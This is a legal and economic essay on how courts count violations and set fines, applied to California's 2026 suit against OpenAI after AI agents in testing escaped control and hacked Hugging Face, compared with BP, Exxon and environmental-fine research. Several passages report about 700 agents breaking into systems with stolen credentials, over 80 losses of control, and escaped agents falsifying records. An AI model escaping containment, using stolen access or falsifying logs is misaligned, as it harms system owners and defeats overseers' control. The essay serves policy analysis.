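OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has worked constructively with Bonta's office. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

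Some evidence supports the claim that the problem is general. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack, has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. But this is a weak defense, because if the whole industry takes too little care, suing one company is a reasonable way to warn the rest.

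SB 53 does not appear to be among the claims, since neither the caption nor Vinyas's list includes it. Yet Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which closely resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. He could also have tried to invoke SB 53 through the UCL, under which a breach of another statute can count as unfair competition.

Bonta probably had good reasons to use the UCL instead of SB 53. SB 53's enforcement clause provides for a fine, while the UCL also offers court orders and the recovery of profits. Under the UCL, Bonta also doesn't have to argue about what OpenAI's framework required or contradict the state official who said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor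 Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would probably have covered the attack more easily, since its fines would have applied to developers whose models caused property damage or theft.

### How California judges choose the unit

The UCL requires the court to impose a penalty for each violation, with a maximum of $2,500 and no minimum. The judge sets the amount after considering factors such as how serious, persistent and willful the misconduct was, how long it lasted and how much the defendant is worth. The statute leaves courts to decide what counts as one violation, and they have chosen different units for different kinds of misconduct.

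In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sellers, the California Supreme Court counted the people who heard the sales pitch, not the false statements in it, so a seller who told one family five lies committed one violation. Violations are harder to count in advertising because nobody knows exactly who saw an ad. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), a state appeals court treated a misleading newspaper advertisement as at least one violation, plus one for each person who read it or responded to it. In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), a case about misleading price comparisons on a shopping website, the trial judge counted days. The penalty was about $6.8 million, far less than the maximum would have been if the judge had counted every customer who saw a misleading price.

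*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) shows how small fines can add up. California sued the company and its subsidiary Ethicon for hiding the risks of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The trial judge counted each time the companies distributed misleading instructions or marketing in the state, or passed on the same message in conversation with doctors and others. The judge found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of a separate false advertising law with the same maximum fine. The judge fined the companies $1,250 for each of the 275,195 violations, half the maximum, for a total of about $344 million.

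The appeals court removed the fines for spoken communications because the state had not shown what the sales staff said. That eliminated 33,565 violations and about $42 million, leaving $302 million. The court did not question counting each misleading document the companies sent as a violation.

The judge in that case effectively chose the total penalty, since the law let him set both the amount per violation and, within reason, the number of violations. What he counted as a violation still mattered because it determined the maximum. For 275,195 violations the maximum was $688 million, which left him plenty of room. If he had counted the handful of different brochures and instruction leaflets instead of the copies, he could not have imposed even $1 million.

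### Bittner and the opposite result

A court can also eliminate most of a fine by its choice of what counts as one violation. Alexandru Bittner failed to file annual reports on his foreign bank accounts for five years. The Bank Secrecy Act allows a fine of up to $10,000 for a violation that isn't willful. The government counted one violation per account per year, 272 in all, and fined him $2.72 million.

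In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court voted five to four to count violations by report rather than by account. Bittner had missed five reports, so he owed at most $50,000. The majority reasoned that the law imposed a duty to file a report, and that someone who files no report breaks that duty once, however many accounts the report should have listed. Congress had tied some penalties for willful violations to individual accounts, which suggested that it knew how to do so when it wanted to.

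Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, also pointed out that the government's method would produce strange results. A person who failed to report one account holding $10 million would face a $10,000 fine, while a person who failed to report a dozen accounts holding $10,001 between them would face $120,000. The number of accounts was a poor measure of how much a person had hidden. The dissenters replied that the regulations required people to report each account, so each omission was a separate violation.

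Bittner could not have known in advance how large a penalty he faced. The trial court counted each report as a violation, the appeals court counted each account, and the Supreme Court split almost evenly between the two. Counting by account produced about 54 times as many violations as counting by report.

*Bittner* interprets a federal statute, so it doesn't bind a California judge applying the UCL, but it is a useful guide to how OpenAI or another developer might defend itself under SB 53. A developer that files no incident report has missed one report, even if the incident involved hundreds of agents. In a part of the opinion that only Justice Jackson joined, Gorsuch added that courts should resolve doubts about a penalty law in the defendant's favor. California courts tend to read consumer protection laws broadly, so Bonta has a better chance of a high violation count under the UCL than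 he might under a new statute about filing documents.

### What OpenAI might owe

In the OpenAI case, a court could plausibly use any of several units to count violations. The table applies the UCL's maximum penalty per violation to each unit, for one defendant. The number of agents comes from Mission Local, and the figure of ten million users is a round number for illustration.

| Unit of violation | Number | Maximum fine at $2,500 each |
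|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face attack | 1 | $2,500 |
| Days on which it took place | 3 | $7,500 |
| Losses of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 |
| Agents that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Users misled about safety | 10 million | $25 billion |

If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation of SB 53, the maximum penalty would be $80 million. This figure is even more hypothetical than those in the table, because Bonta would have to show that every incident broke one of SB 53's rules. Most of the incidents probably didn't have to be reported.

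The UCL's penalty per violation is so low that the total fine would be trivial unless the judge counts something numerous. If the judge counted incidents, OpenAI would owe $200,000, less than many of its engineers earn in a year. Counting agents is a little more promising for Bonta, because he describes break-ins with stolen credentials as fraudulent acts, and each agent that used a stolen credential arguably committed a separate fraud on OpenAI's behalf. But the total would still be under $2 million.

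The $25 billion figure depends on the claim about misleading statements. *Johnson & Johnson* supports counting each misleading communication, but it also shows that the state has to prove what people received. Most people who use ChatGPT have never read anything about how OpenAI isolates experimental models. Under *Olson*, Bonta would need a reasonable estimate of how many Californians saw the statements, which might be tens of thousands. At 50,000 people, the maximum is $125 million, which seems more realistic than $25 billion.

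### How uncertainty affects deterrence

Suppose that two years before this suit, OpenAI's lawyers had estimated that, if the company lost, there was a 99% chance the court would count 80 incidents and a 1% chance it would count ten million users. The expected fine after a loss would have been about $250 million. If they had put the chance of counting users at 0.1%, it would have been about $25 million. Nearly all of the deterrent comes from an outcome the lawyers consider very unlikely, and the size of the deterrent changes tenfold with a guess that nobody can check.

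Companies could respond to this in quite different ways. A cautious one might take the 1% chance of a $25 billion fine more seriously than the average suggests. Another might plan around the most likely result and treat the case as a $200,000 expense. My guess would be the second, if the author of a reference work could have one; 

managers seldom budget for a 1% chance. The uncertainty does help the attorney general in settlement talks, since OpenAI might pay a good deal to avoid even a small risk of a ruinous judgment.

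A large expected fine also gives OpenAI no reason to take a precaution unless the precaution reduces the fine. If the court counts incidents at $2,500 each, halving the number from 80 to 40 saves OpenAI $100,000, which would not pay for the $20 million precaution in the running example. At $1 million each, it saves $40 million, which would. If the court instead counts users who read a misleading statement, halving the number of incidents may save nothing, because the same people will have read the same statement. OpenAI could then avoid the fine most cheaply by promising less.

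Counting incidents can also penalize companies for monitoring well, because a company knows how often it has lost control of its agents only if it looks. A company that monitors its tests well might find 80 incidents, while a careless competitor finds eight and appears ten times safer. Bonta already depends on OpenAI for the number of incidents. A law that fines each incident should therefore set much lower fines for those the company finds and reports promptly, or fine poor monitoring separately.

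Companies may also be unsure whether a court will consider their conduct unfair. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that such uncertainty can make companies more or less careful. A company that knows roughly what the law requires tends to take extra care to be sure it complies, but if the standard could be almost anything, extra care barely changes the odds of losing in court, and the company may take too little. AI developers are closer to the second situation, because nobody has yet decided what the UCL requires of a company that tests dangerous models internally.

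Delay further weakens the fine as a deterrent. California sued Johnson & Johnson in May 2016, and the case ended only in February 2023, when the US Supreme Court declined to hear it. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year would treat a $302 million fine due in seven years as equivalent to about $155 million today.

### The constitutional limit

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines, so a judge can't simply multiply $2,500 by the highest possible count of violations. The leading case is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The money was lawful, and he was taking it abroad to repay a debt. The Supreme Court ruled, again by five votes to four, that taking the whole sum would be "grossly disproportional" to the gravity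 of the offense. His crime was a failure to report, and the maximum fine under the federal sentencing guidelines was $5,000.

California's Supreme Court applied the same principle to civil penalties in *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005). R.J. Reynolds had given free cigarettes to 14,834 people at six public events. The trial court counted each recipient as a violation and fined the company $14.8 million. The Supreme Court sent the fine back for reconsideration under four factors: the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties in similar statutes, and the defendant's ability to pay.

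Johnson & Johnson raised this defense and lost. The original $344 million fine was less than 0.5% of its net worth of about $70 billion. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion, so $25 billion would be about 3% of that, although a valuation by investors is not the same as net worth.

The other factors are more helpful to OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. OpenAI could also cite SB 53 as a similar statute and argue that the legislature considered $1 million enough for a serious breach of a law about catastrophic risk. SB 53's low maximum might therefore hold down fines under other laws. Bonta could reply that SB 53 leaves other remedies in place and that 80 breaches would still justify $80 million.

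This limit is hard to apply to act-based fines, because a company can owe them when nobody has been hurt. In the running example, a judge who looks only at the harm that occurred might find a fine of just over $20 million for skipping the precaution excessive. The fine looks moderate to a judge who considers the risk, because the company created an extra $50 million in expected harm. Legislatures can help by explaining in the statute that the penalty reflects the danger of a breach and what companies gain from it.

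### Florida's larger fine

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The suit is mainly about ChatGPT. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of marketing the chatbot as safe while it encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and collected children's data. The suit also seeks to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

Florida's consumer protection law allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation, four times California's maximum. A violation can be willful even if the company didn't know that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, as long as it should have known. The Florida Attorney General alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13. If the court counted one violation per user, the maximum for one million users would be $10 billion. If it accepted only the claim about children's data and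 counted 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million.

Counting violations by user makes more sense in Florida's case than in California's. Florida's attorney general says OpenAI deceived and endangered the people who used its product, and the company has records of many of them. As Vinyas points out, Bonta's suit treats the owners of the hacked systems and the public at large as the victims. There may be only a few dozen such owners, and no sensible way to count the public. So California's suit, which concerns dangerous testing and is closer to the catastrophes that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent, could easily produce the smaller fine.

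### Court orders and surrendered profits

The other remedies Bonta seeks don't depend on counting violations, and may matter more than the fine. An injunction orders the company to do something or stop doing it. If an injunction delays a new model, the cost to the company grows with its revenue, as in the earlier illustration. A judge who halted risky tests until OpenAI had secured its sandbox would impose that kind of cost without having to calculate it.

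It is hard to know what a court should order. Vinyas calls Bonta's request "somewhat underspecified" and notes that other states have asked for more specific measures, from disclosing incidents to halting the development of new models until third parties have verified the safeguards. A judge has no special knowledge of how to contain an AI agent, and an order that only told OpenAI to be safe would be hard to enforce. The UCL's fine for intentionally violating an injunction is also small, at up to $6,000 per violation. Here the law defines the unit, counting each day of a continuing violation separately, but a full year would still cost only about $2.2 million. Contempt of court is a stronger threat, because a judge can jail executives who defy an order.

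Making a company surrender its profits from a violation removes its reason for breaking the rule only if it is sure to be caught. The amount rises automatically with the gain, and a California law that took effect in 2024 lets the attorney general seek this remedy in UCL cases. If OpenAI saved $20 million by skipping a precaution and had an even chance of having to give it back, it would still come out $10 million ahead on average. The court would have to add a fine of at least $20 million to remove that expected gain.

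The profit is also hard to measure because letting the agents escape produced no sales. OpenAI gained by spending less on safeguards and perhaps by finishing its models sooner, and both sides would need experts to estimate what that was worth. A company that is losing money overall might argue that it has no profits to surrender.

Abatement could cost the most. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a public nuisance case about lead paint in California homes, the trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a cleanup fund. An appeals court limited the order to homes built before 1951, which reduced the sum to $409 million, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The fund's size depended on the cost of removing the hazard, not the number of violations. An equivalent order against OpenAI would make it pay for the safeguards it had skipped.

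But courts issue these orders only after a lawsuit, and AI companies release new models every few months. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, thought the case would probably move too slowly to have any effect unless Bonta sought a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant before trial. Bonta would have to persuade the judge early on that he is likely to win and that waiting would be dangerous, and he says OpenAI has refused to give him the evidence he would need to do so.

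## Deepwater Horizon and fines counted by the barrel

Violations are much easier to count when the legislature has chosen the unit. The Clean Water Act, the main federal law against water pollution, sets the fine for an oil spill by the day or by the barrel. BP paid by the barrel for the Deepwater Horizon spill, and its total fine was the largest civil penalty in the history of environmental law.

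On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst from the Macondo well, which BP was drilling about fifty miles off the Louisiana coast. The explosion and fire killed 11 of the 126 people aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired from Transocean. Oil flowed from the well for 87 days before engineers capped it.

### The price of a barrel

In 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress raised the maximum civil penalty to $25,000 per day or $1,000 per barrel. If the spill resulted from gross negligence (roughly, an extreme departure from reasonable care) or willful misconduct, the maximum was $3,000 per barrel. By 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had raised the two per-barrel rates to $1,100 and $4,300 to adjust for inflation. BP argued that the agency lacked authority to do so, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana disagreed in its *Order [As to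 the Maximum CWA Per-Barrel Civil Penalty]* (2015). The increase from $3,000 to $4,300 added $4.1 billion to BP's maximum penalty.

The same court, under Judge Carl Barbier, held a trial in 2013 partly to decide how much oil had escaped. The government estimated 4.2 million barrels, BP estimated about 2.45 million, and Barbier settled on 3.19 million. The daily rate below comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Summary of RESTORE Act*.

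| Basis | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum by the day | 87 × $37,500 | $3.3 million |
| Maximum by the barrel, ordinary | 3.19 million × $1,100 | $3.5 billion |
| Maximum by the barrel, gross negligence | 3.19 million × $4,300 | $13.7 billion |
| BP's 2015 settlement | 3.19 million × about $1,720 | $5.5 billion |

Counting barrels instead of days multiplied the ordinary maximum fine by more than a thousand and made the fine grow with the harm. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 257,000 barrels, a twelfth as much as Deepwater Horizon, so its maximum fine at the same rates would have been a twelfth as large.

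Per-barrel fines also give a company a reason to limit the damage once a spill has begun. The Macondo well leaked about 37,000 barrels a day on average, so each extra day could add as much as $158 million to BP's fine at the higher per-barrel rate, compared with $37,500 at the daily rate. BP's crews captured 810,000 barrels before the oil reached the sea, which cut the maximum fine by almost $3.5 billion. A fixed fine for the whole incident would have been the same however much oil BP captured.

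Because the fine was set per barrel, BP also had a reason to understate the leak, and it later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over its estimates of the flow. But outside scientists could study video of the leak and pressure readings from the well, so the court did not have to rely on BP's word.

The legal violation is the discharge of oil, so the company owes the penalty even if nobody proves damage. The economic effect is still much more like that of a harm-based penalty, because a company that neglects safety on a well pays no per-barrel fine unless oil spills.

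The maximum is also a poor guide to what a particular company will owe. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Penalty Phase* (2015) lists eight factors that a judge must weigh, including the seriousness of the violation, the violator's culpability and any economic benefit it gained. The ruling concerns Anadarko, which owned 25% of the well but did not operate it. Barbier had already ruled that Anadarko was not negligent, but as an owner it still faced a maximum fine of $3.5 billion. He fined it $159.5 million, or $50 a barrel. Transocean settled for a $1 billion civil penalty, about $313 a barrel.

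### The $75 million cap

A different law, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, governs compensation. It makes the companies responsible for an offshore well pay the full cost of cleaning up a spill, but at the time of the 2010 spill it capped their liability for other damages, such as lost fishing income and harm to wildlife, at $75 million. For a spill the size of Macondo, that is about $24 a barrel, less than a third of what the oil would have sold for.

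A cap like this weakens deterrence in the same way as a lack of assets, because losses above it do not affect the company's choices. Under the act, a trust fund financed mostly by a tax on oil covers costs above the cap, up to $1 billion per incident (Congressional Research Service, *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*). The fund gives victims some protection, but it spreads the cost of one company's carelessness across the industry.

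BP gave up the cap. In a court filing that October, BP (2010) said it had already paid claims "many times over" the limit and would pay all legitimate ones, but it denied gross negligence. It added that Transocean, Anadarko and MOEX, which owned the remaining 10% of the well, had not expressly waived their own limits. The waiver was less generous than it looked. Insurance Journal's *BP Tells Court It Waives $75 Million Limit on Oil Spill Liability* (2010) reported that the Obama administration had been pressing BP to pay and that the company had set up a $20 billion compensation fund. The cap would also have disappeared if a court found that gross negligence, willful misconduct or a breach of federal safety regulations had caused the spill. BP had a good chance of losing on that question, and in 2014 Barbier found gross negligence.

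BP's 2015 settlement with the federal government, five states and several hundred local governments came to $20.8 billion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*, this included the $5.5 billion fine, $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources, and up to $5.9 billion for state and local governments' economic losses. BP had also agreed to pay $4 billion in a criminal case. By early 2018, BP put its total cost at about $65 billion before tax, including the cleanup and payments to businesses and individuals.

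The per-barrel fine was therefore only about 8% of BP's bill. The total bill was roughly $20,000 a barrel, almost five times the highest rate in the Clean Water Act. If the total is even a rough measure of the harm, the per-barrel fine alone would have left other people bearing most of the risk. BP bore most of the cost through unlimited compensation, which it owed partly because of politics and partly because its conduct was so bad. A more careful company that had the same accident could have kept the cap on its liability. The government raised that cap to about $134 million in 2014, which is less than 2% of what BP agreed to pay for damage to natural resources alone.

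### Did the law deter BP?

The law didn't prevent the blowout, but we can't tell from one disaster how many others it prevented. A more useful question is whether the law gave BP enough reason to be careful, given what the company could have known in April 2010.

On the day of the blowout, BP sent home a crew that had come to test the cement sealing the well. Congressional investigators estimated that the test would have cost $128,000 and taken 9 to 12 hours, while canceling it cost about $10,000. The rig cost BP about $1 million a day, so skipping the test saved roughly $600,000. The next table shows how much the test had to reduce the chance of a disaster to be worth that sum, depending on how much BP thought a disaster would cost it.

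| What BP expected a disaster to cost | Smallest reduction in risk that justified the test |
|---|---|
| $75 million (capped damages alone) | 1 in 125 |
| $3.5 billion (maximum fine, ordinary rate) | 1 in 5,800 |
| $13.7 billion (maximum fine, gross negligence) | 1 in 23,000 |
| $65 billion (what BP actually paid) | 1 in 108,000 |

BP could not have known in advance that it would pay $65 billion. Before 2010, the largest civil penalties for oil spills had been in the tens of millions of dollars, and the cap was still in force. But the per-barrel rates were public, and BP also knew that cleanup costs had no limit. If its managers had believed that the test would lower the chance of a blowout by even 1 in 1,000, the ordinary maximum fine alone would have justified it. (It isn't certain that the test would have revealed the bad cement.)

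Accounts differ on why BP took such risks. Barbier found that BP's decisions were "primarily driven by a desire to save time and money", according to Courthouse News Service. He identified eight negligent acts by BP, three of them profit-driven, according to Lewis Brisbois' *BP Bears Brunt of Liability for Macondo Spill and Accompanying Statutory Liability*. Fred Bartlit, chief counsel to the presidential commission on the spill, said in November 2010 that his team had found no one who consciously put money ahead of safety. The commission's report concluded that many of the decisions that increased the risk also saved time and money, whether or not anyone intended that trade-off.

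These accounts are compatible, because people who think a well is safe see cancelling a test as avoiding waste rather than trading safety for money. A larger fine would help only if it made them examine the risk more carefully.

This explanation fits the last serious mistake better than a calculation about profit does. Hours before the explosion, workers ran a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. Canadian Consulting Engineer reports that an expert on the rig called an engineer in Houston to discuss the uncertain results, but neither man acted on them. Barbier found both reckless. The man on the rig was risking his own life, so he probably would not have read the test correctly even if BP had faced $8,600 a barrel instead of $4,300.

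BP's partners had less control and less to gain from haste. Besides its fine, Anadarko paid BP $4 billion to settle claims over the costs of the spill, and MOEX paid BP about $1.1 billion. The risk of such payments gives investors in a well a good reason to choose a careful operator and question its decisions. But neither company ran the rig, and nothing suggests that their potential liability made BP more cautious.

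### What studies of ordinary fines found

The evidence that environmental fines work comes mostly from routine violations. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examines data on 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had a permit limiting how much of two common pollutants it could release into rivers, and had to report its discharges monthly. Regulators recorded 423 violations and imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

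The study compared each mill's chance of a violation with and without a recent fine anywhere in its state. It controlled for inspections, production, differences between states and other factors. In the year after a fine, violations fell by about two-thirds across the state. Mills that had not paid the fine improved almost as much as the one that had, apparently because they now believed the regulator was serious. Warnings, formal orders and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

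Whether regulators issued a fine mattered more than its size. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by only about 0.11%, which implies that doubling a fine would cut violations by about 7%. For minor, frequent violations, regulators probably do better to fine more often than to seek a higher maximum. The deterrent effect on other mills also faded quickly, from about 64% in the first year to 27% in the second.

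Other research mostly supports the finding that enforcement works. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the evidence in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* and concluded that enforcement deters both the companies that regulators punish and others nearby, and that it reduces pollution as well as violations. A later survey by James Alm and Shimshack, *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, agreed that inspections and sanctions deter, but concluded that deterrence can't fully explain how companies behave.

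Fines are also a small part of what enforcement costs a company, since an order to install equipment can cost far more than the accompanying fine. In 2011, EPA enforcement led companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control but brought in only $168 million in fines, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*.

A newer study, *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), supports raising fines for repeat offenders, as New York and Illinois do for AI developers. It modeled how industrial plants respond to the EPA's practice of treating repeat violators of air pollution rules much more harshly. It estimated that charging all violators alike, while keeping total fines the same, would more than double the damage from pollution. Most plants fix problems cheaply before the large fines begin, so much of the deterrence comes from the threat of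 those fines, without anyone having to pay them.

### Reputation is a weak substitute

A company might fear bad publicity more than any fine. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) tested this using share prices in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. If a company's value falls by more than it will have to pay in fines, damages and cleanup, the difference roughly measures its lost reputation.

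The study covered 478 environmental violations from 1980 to 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova. But the legal costs were large enough to account for the losses. By one estimate, damaged reputation made up about a fifth of the fall, but that share was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) repeated the analysis, extended it to more recent cases, and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

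For corporate fraud, by contrast, earlier work by Karpoff and Lott attributed more than 90% of the cost to lost reputation. Fraud usually harms a company's customers, investors or suppliers, who can take their business elsewhere. Pollution mostly harms strangers, such as people living downstream of a paper mill, who have no dealings with the company to cut off.

An AI developer that misleads its users should therefore expect to lose business. A developer whose model helps someone attack a hospital may lose much less, because the hospital may never have been a customer. Embarrassment may still matter to a developer that is recruiting researchers or seeking legislators' trust, but the evidence from polluters suggests that it can't be relied on to make up for small fines.

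### Paper mills, oil wells and AI laws

The findings on fines do not transfer easily to disasters. Shimshack and Ward treat violations as choices because accidental ones are unusual when a mill maintains its equipment properly. A mill manager can see the discharge figures each month, knows roughly what it would cost to lower them, and soon hears if a neighbor gets fined. A driller gets no such regular feedback about the chance of a blowout. Most carelessly drilled wells don't blow out, so a driller can conclude from experience that carelessness is safe.

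The fading effect makes this worse. If a $48,000 fine loses more than half its influence on other mills after a year, the memory of a catastrophe may fade long before the next one. A $5.5 billion fine is far more memorable, but there have been too few spills of that size to test how long its influence lasts.

The disclosure duties in the frontier AI laws look more like a mill's monthly report, since developers control whether they comply and missing documents are easy to notice. There are so few developers that promptly fining one would probably get the attention of all the others. The mill study suggests that even small fines for breaching these duties would work if the attorney general imposed them, and that warning letters would be a poor substitute.

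Reporting incidents is a harder case. Mills reported their own violations, and Shimshack and Ward found no sign that they cheated, but employees who falsified the figures could go to prison. Under SB 53, the company faces a civil fine, and the law requires no monthly measurement that would reveal an omission.

Following a safety framework falls between controlling a mill's discharges and maintaining a well's integrity. A developer makes new decisions about testing and safeguards with each release, so fines could give it regular feedback if auditors checked its work. Preventing a model from helping to cause a pandemic is much closer to preventing a blowout, because a developer can neglect it for years without any visible consequence.

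### What could play the part of the barrel?

A barrel is a good unit for fines because outsiders can estimate how many escaped, each extra one adds to the harm, and the company can reduce the number even after the accident has started. The oil was also easy to trace because it came from one well. No unit for AI has all of these advantages.

Deaths are the most direct measure of harm. American transportation regulators value preventing a death at about $13 million, so a fine at that rate would be about $650 million for 50 deaths and $130 billion for 10,000. But if a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, a court would have to decide how many of the deaths to attribute to the developer, and the fine could easily exceed what the developer could pay. A fine based on dollars of damage would raise the same problems and would be hard to distinguish from ordinary compensation.

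For AI agents that escape, a closer equivalent to the barrel might be the agent-hour, which is one agent operating outside its authorized limits for one hour. Like the barrel, it measures the size of the escape rather than the damage. About 700 agents joined the Hugging Face attack, which lasted roughly 60 hours. If all of them had taken part throughout, that would be 42,000 agent-hours, and a rate of $1,000 would produce a fine of $42 million. Stopping the attack after six hours would have cut the fine to $4.2 million. An hourly fine would therefore give developers a strong reason to detect escapes quickly, which a flat $1 million fine per incident does not.

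This unit is weak because agents are much less alike than barrels of oil. One agent that obtained instructions for a dangerous virus could do more harm than 10,000 that wandered around the internet. Developers could also reduce the count by giving the same work to fewer, more powerful agents. Measuring the computing power that escaped agents used would make this tactic less useful, but computing power would still be a poor measure of danger. The count would also depend on the developer's own records, which escaped agents can falsify.

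Small escapes are common enough for a developer to learn from them. OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control during testing, whereas BP had one Macondo blowout. A modest charge for each agent-hour of an escape, discounted when the developer reports the escape itself, would penalize the minor failures that precede a disaster. Developers would get something like the monthly feedback that paper mills get, and they would owe the money while they could still afford to pay it.

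## Exxon Valdez and the legal ceiling on punitive damages

A charge for each agent-hour would need a new statute. Courts can already make a company pay for more than the harm an accident did, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss. In principle, a jury could use punitive damages to charge an AI developer for the danger that a small accident revealed. But American courts limit these damages by comparing them with the victim's loss, and that comparison works badly for rare catastrophes. A famous dispute over the limit came from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

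### From $5 billion to $507.5 million

On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. The captain, Joseph Hazelwood, was the only person aboard licensed to navigate those waters, but he had left the bridge two minutes before a crucial turn. Witnesses said he drank at least five double vodkas before the ship sailed. His superiors knew he had been through alcohol treatment. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that Exxon offered no evidence that it had monitored him after he returned to work.

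Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the cleanup. It also paid $125 million in criminal fines and restitution, at least $900 million to restore natural resources, and $303 million in voluntary settlements. That comes to roughly $13,000 per barrel spilled, before any punitive damages.

More than 32,000 fishermen, Native Alaskans, landowners and others sought punitive damages. In 1994 a federal jury found both Hazelwood and Exxon reckless, and it ordered Hazelwood to pay $5,000 and Exxon $5 billion. The appeals court twice told the trial judge to reconsider Exxon's award, then cut it to $2.5 billion itself. In June 2008, 19 years after the spill, the Supreme Court limited it to $507.5 million, which was the trial court's figure for the plaintiffs' losses. The average plaintiff's share had fallen from about $156,000 to about $16,000. (An appeals court later added interest from 1996, which roughly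 doubled the sum.)

Judges created much of maritime law, so the Court could choose the rule it thought best instead of asking only what the Constitution forbids. It found that American juries were mostly restrained but hard to predict. In one large study of jury trials, the median punitive award was 62 cents for each dollar of the victim's loss, but a few enormous awards raised the mean to $2.90. The Court also cited two Alabama juries that heard very similar cases, one of which awarded $4 million in punitive damages while the other awarded nothing. The Court reasoned that a penalty should be predictable enough for even a "bad man" who cares only about consequences to work out what he risks.

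The Court doubted that better jury instructions would help, since judges had sentenced criminals inconsistently until Congress introduced numerical guidelines. It also rejected a fixed dollar limit, because there is no standard injury and a court can't revise the figure regularly for inflation. It chose instead to limit the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. Many states used three to one, but they applied it to malicious as well as reckless conduct. Antitrust law triples damages partly to encourage people to sue, which was unnecessary in Exxon's case. The Court therefore relied on the studies, which put the median ratio at about 0.65 to 1, and settled on one to one as a fair upper limit for cases like Exxon's.

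The last step is weak because a median shows what juries usually award, not what makes shipowners careful. The Court defended its choice by describing the spill as reckless but "profitless", without the malice or greed that might justify a larger award. Three of the eight participating justices disagreed with the limit, and Justice Breyer would have kept the $2.5 billion award because he thought Exxon's conduct was exceptionally bad.

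Exxon also argued that the Clean Water Act's penalties barred punitive damages. The Court rejected this because it found no sign that Congress had intended it. An AI developer that pays a fine under one law could therefore still owe punitive damages to its victims, unless the legislature clearly rules them out.

### What due process allows

The one-to-one rule applies to maritime cases, so it will not directly govern most lawsuits against AI developers. Law Journal Newsletters' *Supreme Court Speaks Again on Punitive Damages* (2008) predicted that the ruling would strengthen the argument for a one-to-one ratio in general, but also that some lawyers would argue it had no force outside maritime law.

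A looser limit applies everywhere, because the Constitution's guarantee of due process prevents states from imposing grossly excessive punishments. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court used that guarantee to strike down a Utah punitive award of $145 million against an insurance company, when the plaintiffs' loss was $1 million. The Court declined to set an exact formula, but it said that few awards significantly "exceeding a single-digit ratio" between punitive and compensatory damages would be constitutional. In practice, a punitive award of ten or more times the compensatory damages is rarely safe.

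In *State Farm*, the Court also suggested a stricter limit: when the victim's loss is substantial, the Constitution may allow punitive damages no larger than that loss. The Court considered $1 million substantial, so a company that causes $100 million of damage has a good argument for a one-to-one limit even outside maritime law.

Courts can allow a higher ratio of punitive to compensatory damages when a wrong is hard to detect, or when especially bad conduct does little financial damage. The Supreme Court recognized both exceptions in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) but still struck down a punitive award 500 times the compensatory damages.

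Some states set their own limits. When the Court surveyed state laws in 2008, Nebraska banned punitive damages, Ohio limited them to twice the loss in most cases, and Virginia capped them at $350,000. Virginia's cap is about a third of California's maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53, however many people the developer hurt. California has no general cap on punitive damages.

Most states also require the plaintiff to show gross negligence, recklessness or something worse. An AI agent that breaks into a computer has no legal state of mind, so a victim would need to show that people at the company ignored a serious risk. In *Exxon*, the justices split evenly on whether a shipowner should pay punitive damages for its captain's recklessness. The tie left the jury's finding in place but set no precedent.

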